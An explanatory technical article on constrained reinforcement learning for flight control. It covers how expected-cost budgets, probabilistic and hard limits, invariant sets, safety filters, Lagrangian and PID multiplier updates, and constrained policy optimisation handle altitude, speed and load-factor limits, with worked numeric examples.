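# Constrained reinforcement learning for aircraft and limits that must hold on every flight

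## Flight limits and constrained reinforcement learning

Constrained reinforcement learning methods train a controller by trial and error, usually in simulation, to maximize reward while keeping a measured cost below a threshold. In aviation, the cost usually represents a flight limit. Suppose a pilot tells a learned controller to stay below 3,000 metres because other traffic is crossing above. The pilot expects the controller to stay below that altitude throughout the flight. The standard training methods impose a weaker constraint because they bound only the average cost over many simulated flights.

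Besides altitude, crews and designers mainly limit speed, bank angle, load factor (lift divided by weight, which the pilot feels as g) and position, where the limit is a boundary in the airspace, or "geofence". Some of these limits overlap. In a steady level turn, the load factor equals one divided by the cosine of the bank angle, so a 60-degree bank means 2 g. A limit on bank angle therefore also limits load factor while the aircraft holds its altitude.

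Some limits depend on the airframe. EASA's *CS 25.1503 Airspeed limitations* and the rule that follows it, both in the European certification code for large aeroplanes, require a maximum operating speed that crews may not deliberately exceed in climb, cruise or descent. The manufacturer must set this speed far enough below the design dive speed to make accidentally exceeding the dive speed "highly improbable". The American rule 14 CFR 25.337, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires designers to make transport aeroplanes strong enough for manoeuvres of at least 2.5 g, and more for light types. They may design for less if the aeroplane has features that make it "impossible to exceed these values in flight". Constrained learning has separate mathematical forms for making a violation improbable and making it impossible.

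Other limits apply only to a single flight. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes 2024 tests on a modified F-16 for which the team chose a floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet and a load factor between 0.2 and 4 g. Another crew on another day could choose different numbers. Engineers can build an airframe limit into a learned controller during training because they already know it. They do not know a pilot-set limit in advance, so the controller has to receive it as an input during the flight, or something outside the controller has to enforce it.

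### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning suits tasks that have a clear goal but no obvious way to reach it. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) gives chess as an example. At each discrete time step, the controller receives the state of the aircraft, such as its altitude, speed and attitude, and outputs an action, such as a movement of the elevator. It then receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. The rule that maps states to actions is the policy, written π, and it is usually a neural network. One complete flight is an episode. Training runs many simulated episodes and adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

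The method is attractive for flight control because aircraft respond nonlinearly and it does not rely on simple equations. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty*, a 2026 paper on small unmanned aircraft, attributes the growing interest to this and to possible gains in robustness when the model is wrong.

*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, 2026) describes a small fixed-wing drone trained to chase and intercept other drones. Fifty times a second, its network takes in 38 current measurements, plus the same measurements from half a second and one second earlier, and outputs commands for the throttle and three sets of control surfaces. The drone intercepted manoeuvring targets in real flight.

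Training has to count reward beyond the next step, usually through a discounted sum, which multiplies the reward earned t steps ahead by γ^t. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and sets how far ahead consequences still matter. At 50 steps a second, an event ten seconds away is 500 steps away, so it keeps about 0.7% of its weight with γ = 0.99 and about 61% with γ = 0.999. Van Hamersveld and colleagues raised γ from 0.99 to 0.999 to encourage longer-term planning. The difference could be decisive for an altitude ceiling, because an aircraft in a fast climb may need ten seconds to level off.

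The simplest way to include a ceiling in such a scheme is to add a penalty to the reward. *FALCON-S* (2026), a simulator for aircraft that fly close to the surface, does this in an altitude-keeping task. The reward is highest at the commanded altitude, with further terms for airspeed, smooth control and each step survived, and a deduction for overshooting the target. However, if climbing through the ceiling adds more reward than the deduction removes, the best policy is to climb through it. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, note that penalty weights need tuning and do not guarantee that the limit will hold.

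Engineers can also end the episode at the limit, so that a breach forfeits all later reward. *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) ends its F-18 simulation when the aircraft leaves its flight envelope, and the interceptor's training episodes ended above 1,000 metres. But this rule is part of the simulator, and the trained network contains no such check. The interceptor's 38 measurements do not include its own altitude, so its network has no direct information about how close the ceiling is. The network could have learned behaviour that tends to keep the drone low, but it could not be told to stay below 800 metres on a particular flight.

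### The constrained Markov decision process

The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book, removes the limit from the reward and gives it a separate account. In a Markov decision process the next state depends, up to chance, only on the present state and action. The constrained version adds a cost and a budget. It looks for the highest average reward J_r among the policies whose average cost J_c stays within the budget d:

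$$\max\big\{\, J_r(\pi) \,:\, J_c(\pi) \le d \,\big\},$$

$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \big], \qquad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\, c_0 + \gamma c_1 + \gamma^2 c_2 + \cdots \big].$$

Here r_t is the reward at time step t, and c_t is the cost, a number assigned for breaking the limit. Both depend on the state s_t and the action a_t. The symbol 𝔼_π means the average over the episodes that policy π could produce, given random starting states, gusts and any randomness in the policy. J_r is the average discounted reward per episode, and J_c is the average discounted cost. The budget d is the maximum allowed value of J_c. If there are several limits, each has its own cost and budget.

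If the cost is 1 for every time step above the ceiling and 0 otherwise, at 50 steps a second, then without discounting, a budget of 25 allows an average of half a second above the ceiling per flight. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, one second above the ceiling at the start of an episode adds 39.5 to the total cost, but the same second ten seconds later adds only 0.26. A budget that looks strict can therefore be very loose about violations late in the flight, and people usually choose γ with the reward in mind.

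Unlike a penalty, a CMDP lets the engineer state the limit in its own units and leaves training to determine how to weigh cost against reward. Most algorithms do this by multiplying the cost by an adjustable weight, the multiplier λ. Altman's theory also shows that the best policy for a CMDP may have to act at random, mixing safer and riskier behaviour so that the average cost exactly equals the limit.

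### Three strengths of requirement

The CMDP as written limits the expected cost, which is an average over episodes, so a single flight can exceed the budget as long as others stay far enough below it.

A probabilistic constraint limits how often a flight contains any breach at all:

$$\Pr\left[\, s_t \text{ breaks the limit for some } t \,\right] \le \delta.$$

With δ = 0.01, at most one flight in a hundred may go above the ceiling, whether for a moment or for a minute. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show that the probability of at least one breach is never larger than the expected number of time steps in breach. In the expected form, an undiscounted budget of 0.01 steps per flight therefore guarantees the one-in-a-hundred limit. This budget is stricter than necessary, since it also rules out policies that breach in fewer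 than one flight in a hundred but stay above the ceiling for a while when they do. The argument no longer holds if later steps are discounted.

A state-wise constraint, also called a hard constraint, requires the limit to hold at every time step of every episode. This is what the pilot meant by "below 3,000 metres", although a pilot may have to break a limit on purpose in an emergency. Kushwaha and colleagues use altitude bounds for drones as one of their examples. A constraint can apply at every time step without being hard. For example, one of the seven formulations that Wachi and colleagues review sets a separate limit for each step, but on the *expected* cost, which is an average across flights.

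Stricter forms of constraint usually reduce reward, as Wachi and colleagues note, which is a reason to choose a weaker one where a breach is merely undesirable. It is reasonable to average time spent slightly off the most economical cruising speed, but not time spent in someone else's airspace. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) objects to CMDPs in safety-critical work because they allow rare catastrophic failures on single runs. It also notes that a budget of exactly zero would amount to the hard requirement. That equivalence holds in theory, but a training run only estimates the average from a finite number of episodes.

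Whichever strength of limit an engineer picks, they must also decide when it has to hold. Wachi and colleagues sort algorithms by whether they guarantee safety during training, after it has converged, or both. Algorithms with cumulative budgets are mostly meant to be safe once training ends, while those with step-by-step limits mostly cover training as well. For several well-known methods, including constrained policy optimisation and PPO-Lagrangian, their table lists no theoretical safety guarantee at either stage.

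When a controller learns entirely in a simulator, breaching a limit during training harms nobody, so only the finished policy has to respect it. The guarantee that it does so applies to the simulator, and carries over to the aircraft only as far as the two behave alike. If the controller keeps learning in flight, every experiment is a real manoeuvre, so the limit has to hold during training too.

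### Obeying a limit and being able to keep it

Even a state-wise constraint leaves something out if the controller checks only the present state. Consider an aircraft climbing at 50 m/s that can accelerate downward at 0.5 g, or about 4.9 m/s². It needs 10.2 seconds to bring the climb to zero. Its average climb rate over that time is 25 m/s, so it gains about 255 metres before it is level. In general the height needed is

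$$\frac{v^2}{2b},$$

where v is the rate of climb and b the downward acceleration available. Under a 3,000-metre ceiling this aircraft must begin to level off by 2,745 metres. At 2,900 metres it is legal with 100 metres to spare, and no control input can save it. Even if the controller pushes the nose down at once, the aircraft crosses the ceiling a little over two seconds later and tops out near 3,155 metres.

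Two sets of states describe the situation. The safe set contains every state in which the aircraft currently respects the limit, here every state with altitude z at or below the ceiling. The invariant set is the part of the safe set in which the aircraft can be kept indefinitely with the control it has. For a climbing aircraft this means

$$z + \frac{v^2}{2b} \le z_{\max}.$$

Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) base their account of safety in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* on the fact that some states satisfy every constraint but make a later violation unavoidable. A policy that enters such a state has already made a mistake, even though an altimeter could not yet detect a violation.

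The invariant set depends on the other limits too. In level flight the load factor is 1, and the downward acceleration is approximately g times the amount by which the load factor falls below 1. The F-16 team's lower bound of 0.2 g therefore permits about 0.8 g downward, and the same 50 m/s climb needs only 159 metres to level off. If a pilot with passengers on board forbids anything below 0.8 g, the distance rises to about 637 metres. Tightening the load-factor limit thus lowers the altitude at which the aircraft must begin to level off, even though the ceiling is unchanged. A half-second delay between command and response adds another 25 metres to the distance.

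A safety filter is a component outside the policy that checks each proposed action and changes any that would take the system out of the invariant set. In aviation, this kind of supervision is called run-time assurance. For the ceiling, the filter takes the policy's elevator command, predicts altitude and climb rate one time step ahead, and tests the inequality above. If the inequality still holds, the filter passes the command unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes a command that levels the aircraft off. Oh and colleagues call a filter perfect when every action it outputs keeps the system inside the largest possible invariant set and it never alters an action that was already safe.

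The hard part is finding the invariant set. With two variables, altitude and climb rate, a single inequality describes it. The simplified F-16 model that Singletary and colleagues use has eight variables, and a grid of 100 values per variable grows from ten thousand points to 10^16. Schoellig and colleagues describe two ways to avoid the full calculation. One uses a barrier function h, which is non-negative inside an invariant set, and the filter limits how fast h can decrease. For the ceiling, h could be the right-hand side of the inequality minus the left. The other uses a prepared backup manoeuvre. The filter checks that flying it from the next state would reach a state known to be safe without a breach on the way. For many robots that manoeuvre is braking, according to *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026). A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop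 in the air, so it would level off or turn instead.

A filter's guarantee is only as reliable as the value of b, the sensor readings and the forecast of the next state. The aircraft must also start inside the invariant set. Oh and colleagues assume this for every training episode, which is easy to arrange in a simulator. It is harder to ensure with pilot-set limits, because a pilot can change them in mid-flight. If the pilot lowers the ceiling to 3,000 metres just as the aircraft passes 2,900 metres, climbing at 50 m/s, the aircraft is immediately outside the new invariant set. With 0.5 g available, no filter can keep the overshoot below about 155 metres.

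## Why meeting a limit on average allows individual flights to break it

Suppose a drone can reach its destination by two routes under a 3,000-metre ceiling. The direct route crosses a ridge, takes the drone above the ceiling once and earns a reward of 10. The longer route follows the valley, stays below the ceiling and earns 6. There is no wind, so each route turns out the same way every time. The engineer charges a cost of 1 for a breach and sets a budget of 0.1 breaches per flight. If the policy takes the direct route with probability p, then

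$$J_r = 10p + 6(1-p) = 6 + 4p, \qquad J_c = p \le 0.1.$$

Reward rises with p, so the best policy has the largest p that the budget permits. It takes the breaching route on 10% of flights and earns an average reward of 6.4. This policy is the exact solution to the problem the engineer posed, so the breaches do not come from a failure in training. In any ten flights, the chance of at least one breach is about 65%.

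If the direct route earned 6.01 instead of 10, the optimal policy would still breach the limit on a tenth of flights, because a policy that maximizes reward uses the whole budget as long as doing so earns any extra reward. Kushwaha and colleagues note that a multiplier λ above zero at the optimum means that the policy has used up the budget. When the direct route earns 10, λ is 4, which is the extra reward that each additional unit of budget would add.

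A fixed penalty of 4 per breach would not produce the same policy, because it would make both routes worth 6 and every value of p would score equally well. With a penalty of 3.9 the best policy always breaches, and with 4.1 it never does. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on the theory, explains that whenever the constrained optimum has to randomize, the weighted reward has other maximizers that do not solve the constrained problem, even with the correct multiplier. Lagrangian training therefore keeps adjusting λ.

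Mixing the two routes helps only because the limit is on an average. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) considers a stricter problem, in which the constraint must hold at every step, even under the worst transitions the model permits. If an action can lead to a violation, mixing it with a safe action brings the average at that step within the limit, but the policy can still violate the constraint when it takes the risky action. Under the stricter rule, every action the policy might take has to be safe by itself, so the drone would always fly the valley.

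### How much an optimal policy has to randomize

A deterministic policy has exactly one action for each state. Altman's general result is that in any CMDP with finitely many states and actions and K budgets, some optimal policy uses at most K more actions than a deterministic one, and so randomizes in at most K states. The drone has one budget and randomizes in one place, where the routes divide.

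The result comes from rewriting the problem in terms of how often the policy uses each action in each state. For a policy π, let

$$\nu(s,a) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \Pr\left[s_t = s,\, a_t = a\right].$$

This is the expected number of times that the aircraft is in state s and takes action a, with later times discounted. It is known as the occupancy measure. The average reward J_r is then the sum of ν(s,a) r(s,a) over all states and actions, and the average cost has the same form. Both are linear in ν, which makes the CMDP a linear programme:

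$$\max_{\nu \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} \nu(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

subject to

$$\sum_a \nu(s,a) = \rho(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\, \nu(s',a') \quad \text{for every state } s,$$

$$\sum_{s,a} \nu(s,a)\, c_k(s,a) \le d_k \quad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, K.$$

Here ρ(s) is the probability of starting in state s, and P(s | s′,a′) is the probability of moving to s after taking action a′ in s′. The equations in the middle require that the aircraft be in a state only if it started there or arrived from another state. Dividing ν(s,a) by its total over all actions in s gives the probability that the policy takes action a there.

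Chen, Zhang and Wen (2022), in *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP*, use this form to count actions. The linear programme has |S| + K constraints, where |S| is the number of states. If it has an optimum, it has one with no more positive entries than constraints. Each state that the aircraft visits needs at least one positive entry, so at most K are left for extra actions.

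*On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, by Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, shows that an optimal policy can also be a random choice among at most K + 1 deterministic policies. These can be ordered so that each differs from the next in a single state. For the drone, the choice is between "always direct" and "always valley", with odds of one to nine, and it could be made before take-off.

The programme contains no variable for an individual flight. Two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same average reward and cost, however differently they spread the cost over flights. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. At each step the controller can go left, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, or go right, which ends the episode. Under a limit of five units of damage on average,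 the optimal policy that depends only on the present state goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. One episode in six then has no damage, about a third have more than five units, and about one in 40 has 20 or more. A controller that counts its damage can go left exactly five times and then go right, so it never exceeds five units. Its average reward and damage are the same as the first policy's, so the constraint on average damage does not favour it.

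The blog post points out that randomized decisions are hard to defend in engineering, where people have to account for and explain what a system did. Forbidding them would solve the problem for the drone, since "always valley" is the only deterministic policy within the budget, but it wouldn't be enough for real flights. These vary in wind, weight and starting point, so a deterministic policy can still take different routes on different flights. It could take the direct route on the tenth of flights with the strongest headwinds, and the average would again be 0.1.

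Deterministic policies are also harder to compute. According to McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, finding the best one is NP-hard even with a single constraint, so no known method is fast on every instance. Finding the best policy is also NP-hard under limits on the probability of a breach or limits that must hold with certainty, even when the policy may randomize. Only randomized policies under expected constraints can be computed exactly and efficiently, through the linear programme, which probably explains part of their popularity. In practice the programme is feasible only for small problems. The simplified F-16 model has a grid of 10^16 points and would need a balance equation for each one, so engineers train a network instead.

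### Other breaches that an average can hide

The drone's breach is equally serious whenever it happens, but discounting gives later breaches less weight. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a breach 100 seconds into the flight comes after 1,000 steps and has a weight of 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. Suppose the cost is 1 for every step above the ceiling and the budget is 0.1. On every flight, the drone could stay below the ceiling for 69 seconds, then fly above it for the rest of the flight, and still be within the budget.

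Engineers can avoid this by discounting cost more slowly than reward, or not at all if flights have a fixed maximum length. Wachi and colleagues give a formulation with a separate discount factor for cost. They also show why people tend to use the same factor for both. Reward and weighted cost then combine into a single sum, which an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can maximize.

The average also covers different starting conditions. Suppose half of the training flights leave from a second airfield, where the direct route earns the same reward and stays below the ceiling. Those flights never breach, so flights from the first airfield can breach 20% of the time, twice the rate allowed without the second airfield, and the average is still 0.1. An operator who then flies only from the first airfield will see one breach in five flights, although the policy met a budget of one in ten.

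The blog post shows that this dependence is inherent in CMDPs. Without constraints, a single policy is best from every starting state, but constraints can make the best action in a state depend on how often other episodes start elsewhere. In the post's two-state example, one action earns reward but counts against the constraint. The optimal probability of taking it is 1 when half of all episodes start in that state, 1/3 when three quarters do, and 0 when all of them do.

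Setting a separate average limit for each airfield would stop flights at one airfield from offsetting violations at another, but it would add one more constraint. Flights in calm air can still offset violations in turbulence at the same airfield.

Summing the cost over a flight also loses information. If the cost is height above the ceiling multiplied by time, one second at 300 metres above has the same cost as five minutes at one metre above. The one-metre breach could be within the error of an altimeter, while the 300-metre breach could put the aircraft at the altitude of the traffic the ceiling was meant to avoid. With a cost of 1 per step, height makes no difference, and the five-minute breach has 300 times the cost of the one-second breach. Squaring the height gives the deeper breach 300 times the cost of the shallow one, but enough shallow breaches will still add up to the cost of a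 deep one.

The trade becomes worse if the measured quantity can be negative. Chen and colleagues use scores between −1 and 1 and require their discounted sum to be at least zero on average. If an engineer scored altitude this way, with positive values below the ceiling and negative values above it, a long stretch of low flying could offset a later breach.

### What an average does guarantee

A limit on the average is still a real restriction. Markov's inequality states that if a quantity X is never negative, then for any positive number a

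$$\Pr[X \ge a] \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[X]}{a}.$$

Let X be the undiscounted number of time steps that a flight spends above the ceiling. Setting a = 1 then gives the bound from Wachi and colleagues, under which a budget of 0.01 limits the probability of a breach to one in a hundred flights. A budget of 0.001 therefore still permits up to 100 breaching flights among 100,000 on average.

The budget allows 100 breaching steps per 100,000 flights, which the policy may distribute in any way. As many as 100 flights can breach the limit, but only if each does so for a single step. If every breach lasts 50 steps, only two flights can have one, which matches the inequality with a = 50. An engineer who knows that breaches last several seconds once they begin can therefore draw a much stronger conclusion from the same budget. The drone's breach probability, by contrast, is the highest its budget allows,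 since both are 0.1.

Discounting weakens this guarantee. A single breaching step at 100 seconds adds only 0.00004 to the discounted cost, so a can be at most 0.00004 if the inequality is to cover that breach. With a budget of 0.001, the inequality then gives a bound of about 23, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. To guarantee at most one breaching flight in a thousand over the first 100 seconds, the discounted budget would have to be about 0.00000004. Some researchers instead design the cost so that its average directly bounds a probability.

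### A budget of zero

A budget of 0.001 permits some breaches. Setting it to zero gives the hard limit in theory, as Oh and colleagues noted, because costs that are never negative can average zero only if breaches have probability zero. Castellano and colleagues use this equivalence in one of their proofs. A zero budget also closes the gaps described above. Even a late breach would exceed it, because its weight is small but not zero, and easy flights leave no unused allowance for hard ones.

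Much of the theory behind Lagrangian training assumes Slater's condition, which requires some policy whose average cost is *strictly* below the budget. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) relies on this condition to prove that the best choice of multiplier recovers the full reward of the constrained problem. If costs are never negative, no policy can have an average cost below zero, so the condition always fails when the budget d is zero.

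Slater's condition also keeps the multiplier finite. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022) includes the bound

$$\lambda^* \le \frac{J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\bar\pi)}{d - J_c(\bar\pi)},$$

where π* is the optimal policy and π̄ is any policy strictly inside the constraint. For the drone with a budget of 0.1, π̄ can be "always valley", and the bound is (6.4 − 6)/0.1 = 4, which is exactly the multiplier found earlier. With a budget of zero the denominator is zero and the bound disappears.

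That would not matter much for the drone, because any multiplier above 4 makes the valley the better route. But training raises λ when the measured cost is over the budget and lowers it when the cost is under. The cost can never fall below a zero budget, so each breach during exploration raises λ permanently, and the penalty may eventually swamp the reward.

In other problems no finite multiplier is large enough. Suppose the policy can choose how closely to approach the ceiling, on a scale x from 0 to 1. Its reward is 6 + 4x, and its probability of a breach is x². With a budget d, the best choice is x = √d, and the multiplier is 2/√d. The multiplier is 20 for a budget of 0.01 and 2,000 for a budget of one in a million, and it grows without limit as the budget approaches zero. If the simulator's gusts have no maximum strength, every policy has some chance of a breach, so none satisfies a zero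 budget.

Chen and colleagues prove that the problem is not specific to multipliers. They show that when learning from a fixed set of recorded data without Slater's condition, every algorithm has some task on which its policy is expected to exceed the budget. The excess shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as much data, and no finite amount removes it. When the condition holds, their algorithm trains against a slightly tightened constraint and achieves what they call "zero constraint violation" with high probability. This phrase, common in the literature, means only that the policy's *average* cost is within the budget, so the drone that breaches on 10% of flights has zero constraint violation.

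Smaller budgets require more samples for the same reason. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) shows that the number of samples needed to guarantee that a policy meets the constraint grows as 1/ζ², where ζ is the available slack. With non-negative costs, the slack cannot exceed the budget. If both shrink from 0.1 to 0.001, the bound grows 10,000-fold.

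A policy that appears to meet a zero budget may not actually meet it, because a finite number of flights cannot show whether the breach rate is zero or just very low. If 10,000 independent simulated flights contain no breach, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) shows that if an action does damage with probability μ, it takes 1/μ trials of that action on average to observe the damage, so a one-in-a-million chance takes an average of a million trials.

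The same team nevertheless argues that a hard limit can be *easier* to learn than an average. The learner only has to find out which bad transitions are possible, and one occurrence settles the question. It does not have to estimate their probabilities accurately. In *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, the number of samples needed for each pair of state and action is

$$N \ge \frac{1}{\mu}\log\frac{2|S|^2|A|}{\delta},$$

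where |A| is the number of actions and δ is the acceptable chance of missing a possible transition. The formula assumes that every transition is either impossible or has a probability of at least μ. With 10,000 states, ten actions, δ = 0.01 and μ = one in a million, it requires about 26 million samples per pair, or 2.6 trillion in all. The argument is sound where such a minimum exists and is not too small. In flight, wind and sensor errors vary continuously, and there may be no minimum that an engineer could justify.

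### Quantities that suit an average

Averages are appropriate when harm adds up and someone bears the total. Altman's book takes many of its examples from communication networks, where a controller maximizes throughput while keeping average delay low and one slow packet does little damage. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) defend cumulative limits more broadly in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, arguing that safety in robot motion planning, resource allocation and finance is more naturally judged over a whole trajectory than action by action. Judging the whole trajectory is reasonable for a robot whose motors gradually heat up, but less so for one that might hit a person.

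Fuel is the clearest case in aviation where a limit on the average makes sense. An airline pays for the total, so a flight that burns 50 kilograms more than planned cancels out one that burns 50 kilograms less. The budget is measured in kilograms per flight, and the multiplier is the reward the operator gives up to save one more kilogram.

Noise around an airport is similar when the concern is residents' exposure over a year. The cost should then be sound energy, because decibels are logarithmic and can't simply be added. Wear also accumulates, because each hard turn or landing uses up some of the structure's fatigue life. The cost for wear should be the share of that life used, which rises much faster than the load.

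All of these quantities can also have limits that should not be applied to an average. If an aircraft lands with empty tanks, the reserves it had on the previous flight do not make that landing safer, and later gentle turns do not repair a wing bent by an excessive load. A controller may therefore need an expected constraint on the fuel burned and a state-wise constraint on the fuel remaining.

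## Fixed-wing flight with Lagrangian and trust-region training

Engineers mostly use one of two methods to train a neural network to keep its average cost within a set limit. Lagrangian training subtracts a weighted cost from the reward and adjusts the weight during training. Trust-region training keeps reward and cost separate and limits how far each update may change the policy.

### Lagrangian training

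Lagrangian training replaces the constrained problem with a series of ordinary ones. It maximizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

While λ stays fixed, the budget d only adds a constant to the objective, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can improve the policy by treating r − λc as the reward. The training program runs a batch of simulated episodes, improves the policy slightly on this combined reward, measures the average cost J_c, then adds a multiple of J_c − d to λ, keeping λ at or above zero. It repeats this cycle hundreds or thousands of times.

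Suppose an aircraft earns reward for passing waypoints quickly and has a speed limit of 20 m/s. The cost is the average time per flight that it spends above that limit, and the budget is 2 seconds. Each extra second of overspeed earns 3 points of reward, so the correct multiplier λ is 3. Assume each policy update changes the overspeed by 3 − λ seconds, and λ changes by half of the cost minus the budget. Training starts with 4 seconds of overspeed and λ = 2.

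In the first update, the net gain from overspeed is still positive (3 − 2 = 1), so overspeed rises to 5 seconds. That is 3 seconds over the budget, so λ rises by 1.5 to 3.5. In the second update, overspeed falls by half a second to 4.5, and λ rises to 4.75. In the third, overspeed falls by 1.75 seconds to 2.75, and λ rises to about 5.13.

The cost is now close to the budget, but λ is far above its correct value of 3 and keeps pushing the cost down. By the fifth update the aircraft never exceeds the speed limit, so it gives up reward that the budget would have allowed. λ falls far enough to make overspeed worthwhile again only after this, and by the ninth update the cost is back over the budget, at 3.2 seconds.

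With very small steps, the cost in this example obeys the equation of a weight on a spring. Its rate of change is proportional to 3 − λ, and the rate of change of λ is proportional to the excess cost, so

$$\ddot{J_c} = -k\,(J_c - d)$$

for some positive constant k, where the dots stand for rates of change over training. Nothing in this equation damps the swings. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, analyse the general case and show that damping comes from the curvature of the reward and the cost. The example has none, because its reward and cost both change in straight lines. In their training runs on simulated robots, λ lagged the cost by a quarter of a cycle, so it was near its peak just as the cost came down through the budget.

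### Damping the multiplier

Control engineers would recognise the standard rule for λ as integral control, because λ is a running sum of past excesses. Stooke and colleagues add the other two terms of a PID controller (proportional, integral and derivative), which many autopilots also use:

$$\lambda = \max\!\big(0,\; k_P\,\Delta + k_I\, I + k_D \max(0,\, J_c - J_c^{\text{prev}})\big), \qquad \Delta = J_c - d.$$

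Here I is the running sum of Δ, which the program keeps from falling below zero, and J_c^prev is the cost at the previous update. The proportional term reacts to the present excess and disappears as soon as the excess does. The derivative term reacts when the cost is rising, even if it is still under the budget. In the overspeed example, a proportional term with k_P = 1 removes the oscillation:

| Update | Overspeed, standard rule (s) | λ, standard rule | Overspeed with proportional term (s) |
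|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 3.50 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 4.50 | 4.75 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 5.13 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 4.44 | 1.88 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 3.44 | 1.94 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 2.44 | 1.97 |
| 7 | 0.56 | 1.72 | 1.98 |
| 8 | 1.84 | 1.64 | 1.99 |
| 9 | 3.20 | 2.24 | 2.00 |

That value of k_P suits the example unusually well, and real cost measurements are noisy. Even so, Stooke and colleagues found that proportional control damped most of the oscillation in Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots cross an arena full of hazards. Adding a derivative term also removed the initial overshoot. Raising k_I alone stopped the oscillation too, but it made λ swing between extremes and reduced the robots' reward.

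The settings also depend on the scale of the reward. If an engineer multiplies every reward by ten, the correct λ becomes ten times larger, and the old step size is ten times too small. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the cost's effect on the policy to match the reward's. Learning was then almost identical when they scaled the reward up or down by a factor of ten.

### Later compliance can hide earlier breaches

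Over the first eight updates under the standard rule, overspeed averages 1.91 seconds, which is within the budget, but three of the eight policies exceed the budget and one reaches 5 seconds. This follows from the rule because λ adds up the excesses, which must therefore sum to zero whenever λ returns to an earlier value without touching zero in between.

Some theoretical guarantees have the same weakness. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) bounds the total excess over the budget during training for several algorithms, but for the Lagrangian ones, the bound lets policies under the budget offset those over it. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) attributes this weakness to oscillation, which prevents the individual policies from approximately meeting the constraint. In the experiments of *Truly No-Regret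 Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024), the total excess without offsetting could grow in proportion to the length of training, but adding a regularization term to the Lagrangian prevented this.

An operator installs one policy, not the average of a training run. In the example, the aircraft spends 4.5 seconds per flight above the limit if training stops after the second update and none if it stops after the fifth. Engineers can test several saved policies and choose a compliant one, but the evidence of compliance then comes from the test, not from the convergence theorem.

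### Constrained Policy Optimization

In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) designed CPO to keep every policy close to the budget throughout training. It calculates the trade-off between reward and cost from scratch at each update, so no multiplier carries over.

CPO relies on advantages. The cost advantage A_c(s,a) is the extra future cost of taking action a in state s, compared with what the current policy would incur from there on average, and the reward advantage A_r is the equivalent for reward. From the current policy π_k, CPO looks for the new policy π that maximizes the average reward advantage subject to

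$$J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_c(s,a)\big] \le d, \qquad \bar{D}_{KL}(\pi, \pi_k) \le \eta.$$

The first condition predicts the new policy's cost. The second keeps the new policy within a "trust region" around the old one. D_KL measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, and η sets the size of the region.

The prediction is approximate because it averages over the states that the current policy visits. A new policy that flies faster will reach states that the current one rarely visits. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), a recent extension of the method, notes that this kind of estimate matches the true quantity in value and slope at the current policy. The estimate becomes less accurate as the new policy moves further from the current one, which is why CPO needs the trust region.

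Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting error:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\eta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where ε_c is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With η = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the second term is about 1,400 ε_c. If the cost is at most 1 per time step, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so the bound says nothing unless ε_c is below about 0.07. Achiam and colleagues also give an update that would meet the constraint exactly, but its steps are too small to be practical when γ is close to 1.

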